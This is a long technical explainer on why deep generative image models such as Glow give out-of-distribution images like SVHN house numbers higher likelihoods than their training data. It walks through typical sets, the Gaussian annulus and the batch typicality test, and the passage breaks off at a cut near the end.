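# Whether out-of-distribution images lie outside the typical set of deep generative models

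## Why foreign images with high likelihood are a puzzle

A generative model of images is a probability distribution over images, learned from examples. Some generative models can only produce new images, but others can also compute the probability density they assign to any given image, usually called its likelihood. A system could use such a model to decline to act on inputs with low likelihood, on the grounds that nothing like them appeared in training. Inputs that come from a different distribution than the training data are called out-of-distribution (OOD), or foreign, and images from the training distribution are called in-distribution.

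The proposal to detect unfamiliar inputs with a density model goes back at least to Christopher Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), which treated novel inputs as an important source of error in neural networks. Bishop was concerned that nobody could show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine industrial use, and he tested his measure of novelty on a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines. The method is to fit a density model to the classifier's training inputs, compute the density of each new input, and refuse to classify any input whose density falls below a threshold.

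A classifier needs this second model because its own outputs are a poor guide to novelty. They are probabilities over a fixed list of classes and must sum to one, whatever the image shows. Bishop (1995), in *Neural Networks*, describes a "reject option" that passes a case to a human expert if the largest class probability is too low. This catches a medical image that lies between "normal" and "tumour", but it can miss an image that belongs to neither class, because a network can be confidently wrong about such images. A density threshold should catch them.

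*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) reports that several kinds of model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, all gave a higher density to SVHN, a set of house numbers from street photographs, than to CIFAR-10 itself. Bishop's rule, which rejects inputs whose density falls below a threshold, would therefore pass the house numbers to a classifier that can only label them as frogs, trucks or other CIFAR-10 classes.

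### Density, probability and bits per dimension

Density is probability per unit of volume. To get a probability out of it, one has to integrate over some region $\Omega$ of the space of images:

$$P(\Omega) = \int_\Omega p(x)\,dx$$

The density at a single point is therefore not a probability. It can exceed one, and it can be enormous over a region that is too small to contain much probability, just as a crowded lift has a much higher population density than Belgium but far fewer people.

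Volumes behave strangely in image spaces because these spaces have so many dimensions. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, with red, green and blue values at each pixel, consists of 3,072 numbers, so it is one point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Halving every side of a box in that space shrinks its volume by a factor of $2^{3072}$.

Because these numbers are unmanageable, researchers work with the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the density or probability that a model assigns to one image. Training consists of adjusting the model until the average log-likelihood of the training images is as high as possible. This is the same as minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between the true distribution $p^*$ and the model $p$:

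$$\mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p) = -\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] - H[p^*]$$

The last term is the entropy of the true distribution, the average negative log-likelihood it assigns to its own samples, and it does not depend on the model. No term in this objective involves foreign images. Only the requirement that the model's density integrate to one limits the density on them, so in principle any probability the model assigns to house numbers leaves less for frogs.

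Stored images have whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255, while many models treat pixel values as continuous. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore added a little noise to the images in training, which spreads the density around each image and brings the model's output nearer to a probability. But even a true probability would apply only to that one image. The probability of getting any house number at all is a sum over a vast number of individual images.

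Researchers compare images of different sizes using bits per dimension (BPD), the negative log-likelihood in bits divided by the number of pixel values $D$.

$$\mathrm{BPD}(x) = -\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{D}$$

Lower BPD means higher likelihood. A model that gave equal probability to all 256 values of every pixel would score exactly 8 on any image, so a score of 3.5 means that the model exploits a good deal of structure in the images.

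### The models and the pictures

Nalisnick and colleagues studied one or more models from each of three families. A normalizing flow is an invertible function that maps each image to a point in a latent space, where the points should follow a simple Gaussian distribution. The density of an image is the Gaussian density of its latent point, corrected for how much the function stretches or squeezes volume near the image. Glow, the flow the study focused on, computes this density exactly. An autoregressive model, such as the PixelCNN they used, predicts each pixel value from the ones before it and multiplies the predicted probabilities together, which also gives an exact likelihood. A variational autoencoder (VAE) represents each image as generated from a short hidden code and learns to decode such codes into images; its likelihood must be approximated. They left out generative adversarial networks,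 another well-known family, because evaluating the likelihood of these models was an open problem.

CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house numbers, hold colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. FashionMNIST, with pictures of clothing, and MNIST, with handwritten digits, hold greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 values each. The experiments also included Glow models trained on CelebA, which contains faces of celebrities, and on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs. *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models* (2023) later attributed misleading results to a distribution mismatch in SVHN. The FashionMNIST and MNIST pair is a useful check on the results because it does not involve SVHN.

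### What the models did

The table gives the average BPD that Nalisnick and colleagues measured with Glow.

| Glow trained on | Images scored | Average BPD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training images | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, test images | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN, test images | 2.389 |
| CIFAR-10 | Uniform grey | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random pixels | 15.773 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, test images | 2.958 |
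| FashionMNIST | MNIST, test images | 1.833 |
| SVHN | SVHN, test images | 2.057 |
| MNIST | MNIST, test images | 1.262 |

The gap between the CIFAR-10 test images and SVHN is 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 3,300 bits per image over 3,072 dimensions. The CIFAR-10 model therefore gives house numbers a density roughly $10^{994}$ times that of photographs like those it trained on. For the clothing model, the gap is 1.125 bits per dimension, or 882 bits per image, in favour of handwritten digits.

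Several simple explanations for SVHN's higher likelihoods fail. A few outliers aren't responsible, because histograms of the log-likelihoods show the whole SVHN distribution shifted towards higher values. Overfitting doesn't explain the result either, since CIFAR-10 test images score only 0.078 BPD worse than the training images. SVHN and CIFAR-10 also kept the same order throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped. Averaging five independently trained Glows gave almost the same result. The Glow tested was smaller than the original so that it would fit on one graphics processor, but this worsened its CIFAR-10 score by only about 0.1 BPD.

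PixelCNN, the VAE and RNVP, an earlier flow, showed the same shift as Glow on both pairs of data sets. Glow trained on CelebA also gave SVHN higher likelihoods than CelebA, and Glow trained on ImageNet gave drastically higher likelihoods to SVHN and modestly higher ones to CIFAR-10. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) reports that the problem is less severe in two other flows, MAF and BNAF, which use dense neural networks where Glow uses convolutional ones, though under certain conditions they too give foreign images higher likelihoods than one would expect. So the size of the effect depends on the model, and an explanation based only on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces will have trouble accounting for that.

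The effect is also asymmetric. A Glow trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood than house numbers, as hoped, and a Glow trained on MNIST gives clothing a lower likelihood than digits. House numbers therefore get a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images whichever of the two datasets the model was trained on. This seems to depend on the images as much as on the training. The result for a uniform grey image also suggests this, since it resembles nothing in CIFAR-10 but gets by far the highest likelihood in the table.

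### Why anyone expected a threshold to work

Researchers usually grade a detector by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) defines it as the probability that the detector scores a random foreign input above a random in-distribution one, with ties counting one half. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A detector that treats low likelihood as the sign of foreignness must score well below 0.5 when its model is trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, because it ranks most pairs in the wrong order.

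Foreign images can have higher or lower likelihoods than in-distribution ones, so a detector that flags high likelihoods instead of low ones would also fail. Random pixels, for example, score 15.773 BPD, a far lower likelihood than real photographs get, and the reversed rule would accept them as the most familiar images.

There is a theoretical reason why the original rule looked sound. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) credits Bishop with the observation that detection is a choice between two distributions, the in-distribution one $p_{\text{in}}$ and a foreign one $p_{\text{out}}$. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, the best possible score for that choice is the likelihood ratio

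$$\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

and this score also gives the highest AUROC. Usually nobody knows $p_{\text{out}}$. Suppose, however, that foreign inputs spread uniformly over the region of interest. The numerator is then a constant, so ranking images by the ratio gives the same order as ranking them by low $p_{\text{in}}$, and a threshold on the density is optimal. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proves this for AUROC, building on Bishop's argument.

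House numbers, like photographs, are concentrated in a small part of the space of images rather than spread uniformly over it, so the guarantee does not apply. The table gives some indication of what the ratio would achieve. Glow trained on SVHN gives SVHN images 2.057 BPD, against 2.389 from Glow trained on CIFAR-10, a difference of about 1,020 bits per image in favour of the SVHN model. Using that difference requires both models, so it is not an option for someone who has only the CIFAR-10 model and does not know what kind of images will turn up.

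This means that foreign images are not guaranteed to have low density. It does not explain why the density is high on house numbers in particular, which the model has never seen.

### The house numbers that never appear

If the model favoured house numbers in the ordinary sense, they should appear among the new images drawn from it. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using a Test for Typicality*, point out that sampling from the CIFAR-10 model never generates images that look like SVHN, although SVHN has the higher likelihood. Because any batch of samples is finite, this supports the conclusion that such images are very improbable, but not that they are impossible. Their absence is still surprising given a density advantage of 3,300 bits.

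A model can assign higher density to house numbers than to CIFAR-like photographs and still sample them less often, because probability is density times volume. As a crude illustration, suppose the photographs fill one box in the space of images and the house numbers fill a smaller one. If the smaller box is narrower by a factor of $2^{1.075}$, about 2.1, in every direction, its smaller volume exactly cancels the house numbers' density advantage of 1.075 bits per dimension. If it is narrower still, the house numbers have less total probability than the photographs. Real sets of images are nothing like boxes, but the calculation shows how little narrowing is enough to cancel the density advantage.

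The 2019 paper conjectures that SVHN's images of house numbers lie in a region of high density outside the model's typical set. The typical set is roughly the set of outcomes whose likelihoods are close to the average for the model's own samples, and it holds nearly all of the probability. The standard illustration is a high-dimensional Gaussian, whose density peaks at the centre even though its samples almost never land near there. If the conjecture is right, the model may be sound, and the mistake was to look for foreign images only where the density is low.

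The arithmetic allows foreign images to be dense but atypical, but it does not show that they are. House numbers might get high likelihoods because they are simple pictures, largely blank and easy to predict. The learned density might also be wrong about them, since the training data included no images of that kind, although the 2018 paper could not conclude that the behaviour was a pathology of the models.

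## What a typical set is

Typical sets come from information theory, the mathematics of compressing and transmitting messages. A biased coin shows why they matter here. Suppose a coin has a 90% chance of landing heads, and someone tosses it 100 times. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, which is about 3.5 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 90 heads and 10 tails. But only one sequence is all heads, while about 17 trillion have exactly 10 tails. A run of 100 tosses therefore has exactly 10 tails about 13% of the time, and is all heads about once in 38,000 runs.

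If the conjecture about house numbers is right, they are to the CIFAR-10 model what the all-heads sequence is to this coin.

### The definition

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, considered how many sequences of $N$ symbols are needed to reach a total probability $q$, taking the most probable first. He proved that the logarithm of this number, divided by $N$, approaches the entropy per symbol $H$ as $N$ grows, whether $q$ is 0.5 or 0.999. He concluded that, for most purposes, one can treat the long sequences as though there were just $2^{HN}$ of them, each with probability $2^{-HN}$.

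Thomas Cover and Joy Thomas, in their textbook *Elements of Information Theory*, define a set of such sequences directly by likelihood. For a margin $\epsilon > 0$, the typical set consists of all sequences of length $N$ that satisfy

$$\left| -\frac{1}{N}\log p(x_1,\dots,x_N) - H \right| \le \epsilon$$

In words, the negative log-likelihood per symbol must lie within $\epsilon$ of the entropy. Each value of $\epsilon$ gives a different typical set. A sequence can fail this condition by being too probable as well as by being too improbable.

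The coin's entropy is 0.469 bits per toss. With a margin of 0.1 bits, the typical set for 100 tosses contains the sequences with 7 to 13 tails, which together have a probability of about 76%. For 1,000 tosses and the same margin, it contains the sequences with 69 to 131 tails, which together have a probability of about 99.9%. The all-heads sequence is in neither set because its negative log-likelihood is only 0.152 bits per toss, which is below the entropy by more than the margin.

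This rise towards one is the asymptotic equipartition property. For independent symbols, it follows from the law of large numbers. The probability of the whole sequence is a product, so its logarithm is a sum, and the left-hand term in the definition is an average of $N$ independent values of $-\log p(x_n)$. Each value has the entropy as its expected value, so the average for a long enough sequence is almost certain to fall within any fixed margin of the entropy.

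The set is also small. Each member has a probability of at least $2^{-N(H+\epsilon)}$, and their probabilities sum to at most one, so there are at most $2^{N(H+\epsilon)}$ members. For 1,000 tosses, that is at most $2^{569}$ of the $2^{1000}$ possible sequences. "Equipartition" means that the members have roughly equal probabilities, but only in a loose sense, since with these numbers one member can be up to $2^{200}$ times as probable as another.

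For continuous data, the definition uses densities instead of probabilities and volumes instead of counts. It also uses differential entropy, which can be negative, unlike the entropy of a discrete variable.

### Many images or many pixels

The definition applies to sequences, and there are two ways to get a sequence out of images.

In the batch reading, each symbol is a whole image and the sequence is a batch of $M$ images. If the images are drawn independently from one distribution with finite entropy, the equipartition property holds whatever they look like, but it applies to the batch average and doesn't restrict any single image. For example, if half the pictures in a collection are simple diagrams that score 2 BPD and the other half are photographs that score 5, the entropy is about 3.5 BPD. Nearly every batch of 1,000 pictures will average between 3.35 and 3.65, but no single picture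 will score near 3.5. For single pictures, the typical set with a small margin is therefore still defined but has zero probability.

In the pixel reading, the sequence is a single image, and its symbols are the image's 3,072 pixel values. The Gaussian illustration uses this reading. In their 2019 paper, Nalisnick and colleagues state the equipartition property for large $N$ and then apply the definition to a single draw from a Gaussian, where $N = 1$. To reconcile the two, they explain in a footnote that where the log-likelihood is a sum over dimensions, $\log p(x) = \sum_j \log p(x_j)$, the definition can be applied across the dimensions of one sample instead of across many samples.

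That sum requires the pixel values to be independent of one another, and drawing images independently does not make the pixels within each image independent. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, and image models use this. PixelCNN's log-likelihood is also a sum of 3,072 terms, but each term depends on the pixels before it. If the top half of a picture is empty sky, the bottom half may well be easy to predict too, and then the terms all deviate from their averages in the same direction instead of cancelling.

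A detector that judges one image at a time needs the pixel reading, while independent sampling supports only the batch reading.

### A Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions

The standard Gaussian is the case where the pixel reading works perfectly, because its components are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. For a point $x$ with $D$ components,

$$-\log p(x) = \frac{D}{2}\log 2\pi + \frac{\|x\|^2}{2}$$

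so the density depends only on the distance $\|x\|$ from the centre. Fradelizi, Madiman and Wang (2015), in *Optimal Concentration of Information Content for Log-Concave Densities*, open with a short calculation of how that distance behaves. The squared distance is a sum of $D$ independent squares, each with mean 1 and variance 2. Its mean is therefore $D$ and its variance $2D$.

With $D = 3{,}072$, the squared distance has a mean of 3,072 and a standard deviation of about 78. Samples therefore lie near radius $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4$, with more than 99% between 53.4 and 57.4. The log-density is a constant minus half the squared distance, so it has a standard deviation of only about 39 nats (a nat is the natural-logarithm unit, about 1.44 bits), or less than 0.02 BPD.

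At the centre, $\|x\|^2$ is zero, and the log-density exceeds the average by $D/2$, which is 1,536 nats, 0.72 BPD or about 39 standard deviations. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) note in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* that this gap grows in proportion to the dimension. The standard deviation grows only with the square root of the dimension, so the centre lies more standard deviations above the average as the dimension increases. In two dimensions it is only one standard deviation above.

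Samples avoid the densest region because there is so little of it. All the points at distance $r$ form a shell, and the volume of a thin shell grows as $r^{D-1}$. The probability that a sample lies at distance $r$ is the density multiplied by this volume:

$$P(r) \propto r^{D-1}\, e^{-r^2/2}$$

Moving from the typical radius halfway to the centre raises the density by a factor of about $2^{1661}$ but shrinks the shell by a factor of $2^{3071}$, so the probability of landing in the shell falls by a factor of about $2^{1410}$. A standard tail bound puts the chance of landing within half the typical radius below $10^{-424}$. This does not happen in one dimension, where a shell is two points at any distance from the centre, so samples cluster around the peak.

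Nalisnick and colleagues illustrate this with a Gaussian centred on the all-grey image. A sample from it is grey plus a little independent noise on every pixel value. Grey is the most likely value for each pixel taken alone, but for all 3,072 values to be almost exactly grey at once would be like tossing nothing but heads. For a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, a single image belongs to their typical set if

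$$\frac{1}{2}\left| D - \frac{\|x-\mu\|^2}{\sigma^2} \right| \le \epsilon$$

where $\mu$ is the centre. This is a shell of radius $\sigma\sqrt{D}$, and the concentration of samples in it is known as the Gaussian annulus theorem.

Nearly every sample is typical, but the formula also classes as typical some images that look nothing like samples. For example, a uniform image in which every pixel is one standard deviation brighter than grey has a squared distance of $D\sigma^2$ from the centre, so it sits in the middle of the shell and its negative log-density equals the entropy. The model will practically never generate this image, because it has no noise and the typical set contains an enormous number of other points.

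The Gaussian is only a rough analogy for image models. Stretching or tilting a Gaussian shifts the log-density of every point by the same constant, so in 3,072 dimensions the centre of any Gaussian has a log-density 0.72 BPD above that of its average sample, and no point has a higher one. The house numbers' advantage under Glow is larger, at 1.075 BPD, which is possible because a flow's volume correction differs from image to image.

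### The typical set and its neighbours

Discussions of out-of-distribution images often confuse the typical set with other sets that also contain most or all of the probability. The table compares these sets for the standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, using 99% for any set defined by a target probability.

| Set | Which points belong | In the Gaussian | Includes the centre? |
|---|---|---|---|
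| Typical set | Negative log-density within a margin of the entropy | Shell around radius 55.4 | No |
| Highest-density region | Density above a cut-off, chosen to capture 99% | Ball of radius 57.1 | Yes |
| Minimum-volume set | The smallest set that captures 99% | The same ball | Yes |
| Support | Any positive density | The whole space | Yes |

The highest-density region and the minimum-volume set coincide because dense places hold more probability per unit of volume. To capture 99% of the probability in the smallest volume, one adds points in order of decreasing density until the total reaches 99%. There is a choice about which points to include only if the density has a flat stretch exactly at the cut-off. Shannon also began his count with the most probable sequences, so his collection includes the all-heads sequence, which the typical set leaves out.

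Bishop's density threshold accepts a highest-density region, and a typical-set rule accepts the same region without its dense core. The core contains almost none of the region's probability or volume, although it would seem to fill most of the ball in any drawing. In the Gaussian, the ball of radius 53.4 has less than one part in $10^{96}$ of the volume of the ball of radius 57.4.

The same holds in general for long sequences of independent symbols. *Asymptotic Equipartition Property* (Trîmbiţaş, 2012), lecture slides based on Cover and Thomas, gives the theorem that any set with high probability must have at least about $2^{NH}$ members, to first order in the exponent. The typical set is of that size, so it is close to the smallest set with high probability, though not the smallest. Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote.

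A detector can therefore accept either region with practically no difference for in-distribution images. The choice matters only if out-of-distribution images fall in the dense core. High probability alone is no reason to exclude the core, so excluding it requires a separate argument.

Being in a model's support is a much weaker condition than being in its typical set. A Gaussian gives positive density to every point in space, and a flow with a Gaussian latent space gives positive density to every image. The support of the CIFAR-10 model therefore includes images of house numbers and random noise. Together, the images outside the typical set have low but nonzero probability under the model.

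### When a single sample must be typical

The negative log-density of a Gaussian sample stays close to the entropy in high dimensions because the Gaussian's components are independent. Bobkov and Madiman (2010) write in *Concentration of the Information in Data with Log-Concave Distributions* that there is usually "no reason" why this should hold for other distributions. The mixed collection of diagrams and photographs is a simple counterexample, since adding pixels would not bring the two groups any closer together in BPD. Nalisnick and colleagues wrote that the high dimension of natural images alone was "enough to suspect" an effect like the Gaussian annulus, but proving it requires some further condition on the distribution.

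The simplest such condition is that the components are independent. The gap between a sample's negative log-density and the entropy is then the sum of the gaps for each component. Unless a few components dominate, these gaps mostly cancel, and the total gap grows roughly with $\sqrt{D}$ while the entropy usually grows with $D$.

The equipartition property can also hold when components depend on one another, if the sequence is stationary and ergodic. Stationary means that the statistics are the same at every position, and ergodic means that one long sequence eventually displays the statistics of the whole source. Shannon, Brockway McMillan and Leo Breiman established the property for discrete sequences of this kind, and Bobkov and Madiman credit Andrew Barron and Steven Orey with the definitive version, which also covers continuous values. The theorem describes a limit as the sequence length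 goes to infinity and does not give a margin for a sequence of 3,072 values.

Bobkov and Madiman's own theorem does supply one. It covers log-concave densities, which are those whose logarithm is a concave function. At the midpoint between any two points, such a density must be at least the geometric mean of its values at the two points, so it cannot have two separate peaks with a valley between them. Gaussians qualify, as do exponential distributions and uniform distributions over convex regions, and the components may depend on each other in complicated ways. For a sample $X$ from a log-concave density $f$ in $D$ dimensions with entropy $h$, the theorem gives

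$$P\left( \left| -\frac{1}{D}\log f(X) - \frac{h}{D} \right| \ge s \right) \le 3e^{-s^2 D/16}, \qquad 0 \le s \le 2$$

In 3,072 dimensions, the chance that a sample's log-density differs from the average by more than 0.25 nats (0.36 bits) per dimension is below 2 in 100,000.

Later work tightened this result by showing that the variance of the log-density is at most $D$ for every log-concave density. Van Hoang Nguyen and Liyao Wang first obtained this bound independently in their doctoral theses, and Fradelizi and colleagues give a short proof. In 3,072 dimensions, the standard deviation is therefore at most about 55 nats, compared with 39 for the Gaussian. The variance is exactly $D$ when the components are independent and exponential, so no smaller bound holds for all log-concave densities.

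Photographs probably don't satisfy the log-concave condition, because the midpoint between a photo of a frog and a photo of a truck is a double exposure, which is an unlikely photograph. Wang and colleagues knew of concentration results for general distributions only in the log-concave and stationary ergodic cases, and they judged that neither case describes the distributions in many practical applications. Nobody has shown that image distributions, or the densities that Glow and PixelCNN learn from them, meet any of these conditions, so finding out whether the likelihoods of single images concentrate requires measurement.

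## The claim that SVHN digits are dense but atypical

Nalisnick and colleagues note in their 2019 paper that Hyunsun Choi and colleagues had already considered typicality as an explanation for the house numbers and decided that it was not a crucial factor.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, later called this idea the typical set hypothesis and separated it into two claims. The first is that the out-of-distribution images of interest can have high likelihood and still lie in regions of small total probability. The second is that detection methods should take the typical set into account instead of looking only for low likelihood.

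### The argument in five premises

The 2019 paper does not number its steps. Written out, the argument needs these:

1. The likelihoods of in-distribution images concentrate, so that nearly all of them are close to one value.
2. The high density of the house numbers marks a region that holds almost no probability.
3. House numbers therefore fall outside the typical set.
4. The model's likelihood is the right quantity for measuring typicality.
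5. The learned density is accurate for house numbers, although the training data contained none.

Most of the argument depends on the likelihoods being concentrated. If nearly all of the CIFAR-10 model's samples score within 0.1 BPD of 3.4, then images that score 2.4 belong to a set the model almost never samples from, whatever they depict, and premises 2 and 3 follow. If the samples instead range from 2 to 5 BPD, a score of 2.4 is unremarkable, and the likelihood of a house number is little evidence of whether the model could generate it.

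Without concentration, premise 3 does not follow from premise 2, because a region can hold almost no probability and still lie inside the typical set, as the region around the uniformly brightened grey image does under the Gaussian. In 3,072 dimensions, almost any small region is improbable. So evidence that the model never generates house numbers is not automatically evidence that they lie outside the typical set.

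Premise 4 matters because the typical set reduces each image to a single number. Nalisnick and colleagues propose to treat a batch of images as coming from the model if it belongs to the typical set, and as foreign otherwise. Rejecting a large batch that falls outside the set is safe, since large batches from the model rarely do. Accepting a batch inside the set is risky, because images of any kind can happen to have the right average likelihood. They prove that the test will detect a foreign distribution as batches grow, unless that distribution's typical set lies inside the model's. They add that this can happen more easily when the model has higher entropy, because its typical set is then larger. In other words, the test fails if the foreign images have the same average likelihood under the model as in-distribution ones. SVHN is a favourable case because its average likelihood is far from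 that of the in-distribution images.

### Whose typical set?

Whether the argument needs premise 5 depends on which distribution the typical set belongs to. The 2019 paper's abstract refers to the model's typical set. Zhang and colleagues point out in a footnote that the paper does not mention errors in the model's density, and that later researchers have taken its claim to be about the typical set of the data distribution.

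On the first reading, house numbers fall outside the set of images whose likelihood under Glow is typical of Glow's own samples. The model's density determines this set, so the claim could be true even of a badly mistaken model and does not need premise 5. One can check the claim by drawing samples from Glow and comparing their likelihoods with those of house numbers. But it gives no reason to think that the model's density on house numbers is correct.

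On the second reading, the true distribution behind CIFAR-10 gives house numbers a higher density than frogs and trucks, and a perfect model would do the same. This reading needs Premise 5, because nobody knows the true density and the learned density is the only evidence about it. It also requires house numbers to lie in the support of the CIFAR-10 distribution, which Zhang and colleagues find implausible. They would not expect to draw a house number from CIFAR-10 even with infinitely many samples, though they concede that nobody can test this.

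*Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Morningstar, Ham and colleagues, 2020) combines the two by defining a generalised typical set that takes the likelihoods from the model and the entropy from the true distribution. The test in the 2019 paper uses a slightly different reference value, the average negative log-likelihood of the training images. With enough images, this average approaches the true entropy plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the model. That sum equals the model's entropy if the model is perfect, but may not otherwise. So in practice the test compares new images with real in-distribution images, as scored by the model. This is sensible for a detector, but a batch can fail the test without lying outside the typical set of either distribution.

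### Images the model never draws

Nalisnick and colleagues support the conjecture with two observations. The CIFAR-10 model's samples contain no house numbers. The clothing model assigns an all-black image the highest density of any input they tested, yet never generates one.

The all-black image is a good match for the all-heads sequence. FashionMNIST pictures show a garment on a black background, so black is a very likely value for many individual pixels, but an all-black image contains no garment. In the 2018 experiments it scored 0.339 BPD under Glow, against 2.958 for the clothing test images. Over 784 pixels the difference is about 2,050 bits, so the model gives the all-black image a density about $10^{618}$ times that of an average test image. The grey image that scored 0.589 BPD under the CIFAR-10 model is a similar case.

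House numbers fit the analogy less well, partly because the images are varied. Nalisnick and colleagues split Glow's log-likelihood into the Gaussian density of the latent point and a correction for volume. SVHN scored slightly lower than CIFAR-10 on the Gaussian density, as one would hope for out-of-distribution images, and its higher total likelihood came entirely from the volume correction. So if house numbers lie in a dense core, it is not the core of the latent Gaussian.

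The evidence from samples is also informal, since it rests on looking at generated pictures, some of which appear in a figure in the 2018 paper. If 1,000 samples contain no house number, the probability of generating one is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. That limit is far larger than the $10^{-424}$ that bounds the inner half of the Gaussian's shell. The true probability may well be much lower than 0.3%, since the samples look nothing like house numbers, but counting samples cannot establish that.

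Both observations support premise 2 as a statement about the model, but they don't show whether its density is accurate. Zhang and colleagues attribute the absence of house numbers from the model's samples to poor estimation in regions of small volume, where an error hardly affects what the model generates. The samples would therefore look the same whether the model was right or wrong to give house numbers a high density.

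### The typicality test

Nobody can write down the typical set of a neural network model, so Nalisnick and colleagues check membership by computing likelihoods. The test needs a trained model, its training images and validation images, which are in-distribution but were not used in training. It has five steps.

1. Compute the average negative log-likelihood of the training images. Call it $\hat H$. This stands in for the entropy.
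2. Choose a batch size $M$. Draw $K = 50$ batches of $M$ images from the validation set, with replacement, so that an image can turn up more than once. This resampling procedure is called the bootstrap.
3. For each of these batches, compute the distance between the batch's average negative log-likelihood and $\hat H$.
4. Set the threshold $\epsilon_M$ at the 99% quantile of the 50 distances.
5. When a new batch $\tilde x_1, \dots, \tilde x_M$ arrives, flag it as out-of-distribution if

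$$\left| -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log p(\tilde x_m) - \hat H \right| > \epsilon_M$$

Unlike Bishop's rule, this test can fail a batch for being too likely, because it takes an absolute value. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) describes typicality tests as essentially two thresholds on the likelihood, one at each end. Everything up to step 4 happens before any new images arrive, and after that the only substantial computation is evaluating $M$ likelihoods.

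For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the average negative log-likelihood differs from $\hat H$ by 0.078 BPD on CIFAR-10 test images and by 0.997 BPD on SVHN. With any threshold between these two values, the test will accept a large enough batch of CIFAR-10 test images and reject a large enough batch of SVHN images.

Step 2 uses validation images because of the small gap between training and test images. The average of a very large batch of new photographs would settle about 0.078 BPD from $\hat H$. As the batch size grew, a threshold based on training images would eventually become narrower than this gap, and the test would then flag ordinary photographs.

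With only 50 bootstrap batches, the 99% quantile is practically the largest distance, so the threshold varies noticeably between runs. The authors report that a larger $K$ did not markedly change performance. They aimed for a false alarm rate of about 1%.

### House numbers in batches

For each data set, Nalisnick and colleagues used 5,000 test images to set the threshold and another 5,000 to form batches, and they repeated this ten times with different splits. The table gives the average share of batches that the test flagged, which is the false-alarm rate when the batches come from the model's own training distribution.

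| Glow trained on | Batches from | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| ImageNet | SVHN | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| SVHN | SVHN | 1% | 0% | 2% |

With the CIFAR-10 model, the typicality test catches every batch of ten SVHN images, the reverse of what Bishop's rule gives. At two images per batch it catches only 42%, with a standard deviation of nine percentage points over the ten repetitions. Detecting CIFAR-10 images with the model trained on SVHN is easy, because they have low likelihoods under that model and a one-sided threshold would catch them too.

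Not much of this depends on the theory of typical sets. The authors also ran a t-test, the standard statistical test for a difference between two averages, on the same likelihoods. It flagged 44% of SVHN batches of two under the CIFAR-10 model and 76% under the ImageNet model, and all batches of ten under both. The typicality test and the t-test do about equally well, and both compare average likelihoods and react to differences in either direction. A version of the typicality test that works in Glow's latent space did much worse on SVHN.

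Batches make the task easy because averaging reduces the scatter between individual images without changing the gap between the mean likelihoods of photographs and house numbers. If the likelihoods of single photographs have a standard deviation of $s$, their average over $M$ independent photographs has a standard deviation of $s/\sqrt{M}$.

A rough calculation illustrates how quickly the threshold tightens as batches grow. Suppose the BPD of single CIFAR-10 images is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.55, a guess chosen to roughly reproduce the 42%. A threshold with 1% false alarms lies 2.58 standard deviations from the average, which is 1.42 BPD for single images, 1.00 for batches of two and 0.45 for batches of ten. The average house number lies 0.997 BPD from the CIFAR-10 average, so most single house numbers would pass, about half the batches of two would fail, and nearly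 every batch of ten would fail.

Morningstar and colleagues derive a bound that makes the same point more generally. In the notation used here, with a typical set of margin $\epsilon$ around the true entropy, the probability that a batch of $M$ in-distribution images falls outside satisfies

$$P(\text{outside}) \cdot \epsilon^2 \le \mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p)^2 + \frac{1}{M}\,\mathrm{Var}_{p^*}[\log p(x)]$$

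The divergence term measures how wrong the model is and does not depend on batch size. The variance term measures how much the likelihoods of individual images scatter, and it falls in inverse proportion to the batch size. Ordinary training reduces the divergence but does not directly reduce the variance, so a well-trained model can still be unreliable for judging single images.

Large batches also pose a practical problem. Morningstar and colleagues object that every image in a batch must come from the same source, and that performance noticeably degrades as the batch size falls to one. Someone who wants to protect a classifier from unfamiliar inputs, as Bishop did, has to decide about each input as it comes in, and few real systems receive inputs already sorted by source.

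### House numbers one at a time

Wang and colleagues tested single images by measuring the distance between an image's log-likelihood and the median for in-distribution images, a two-sided score. They describe this as checking whether an image is in the typical set. Their autoregressive models were PixelCNN++ for CIFAR-10 and CelebA and PixelSNAIL for TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They also tested VAEs with hidden codes of 64 and 512 numbers, and a multivariate Gaussian fitted to the pixels.

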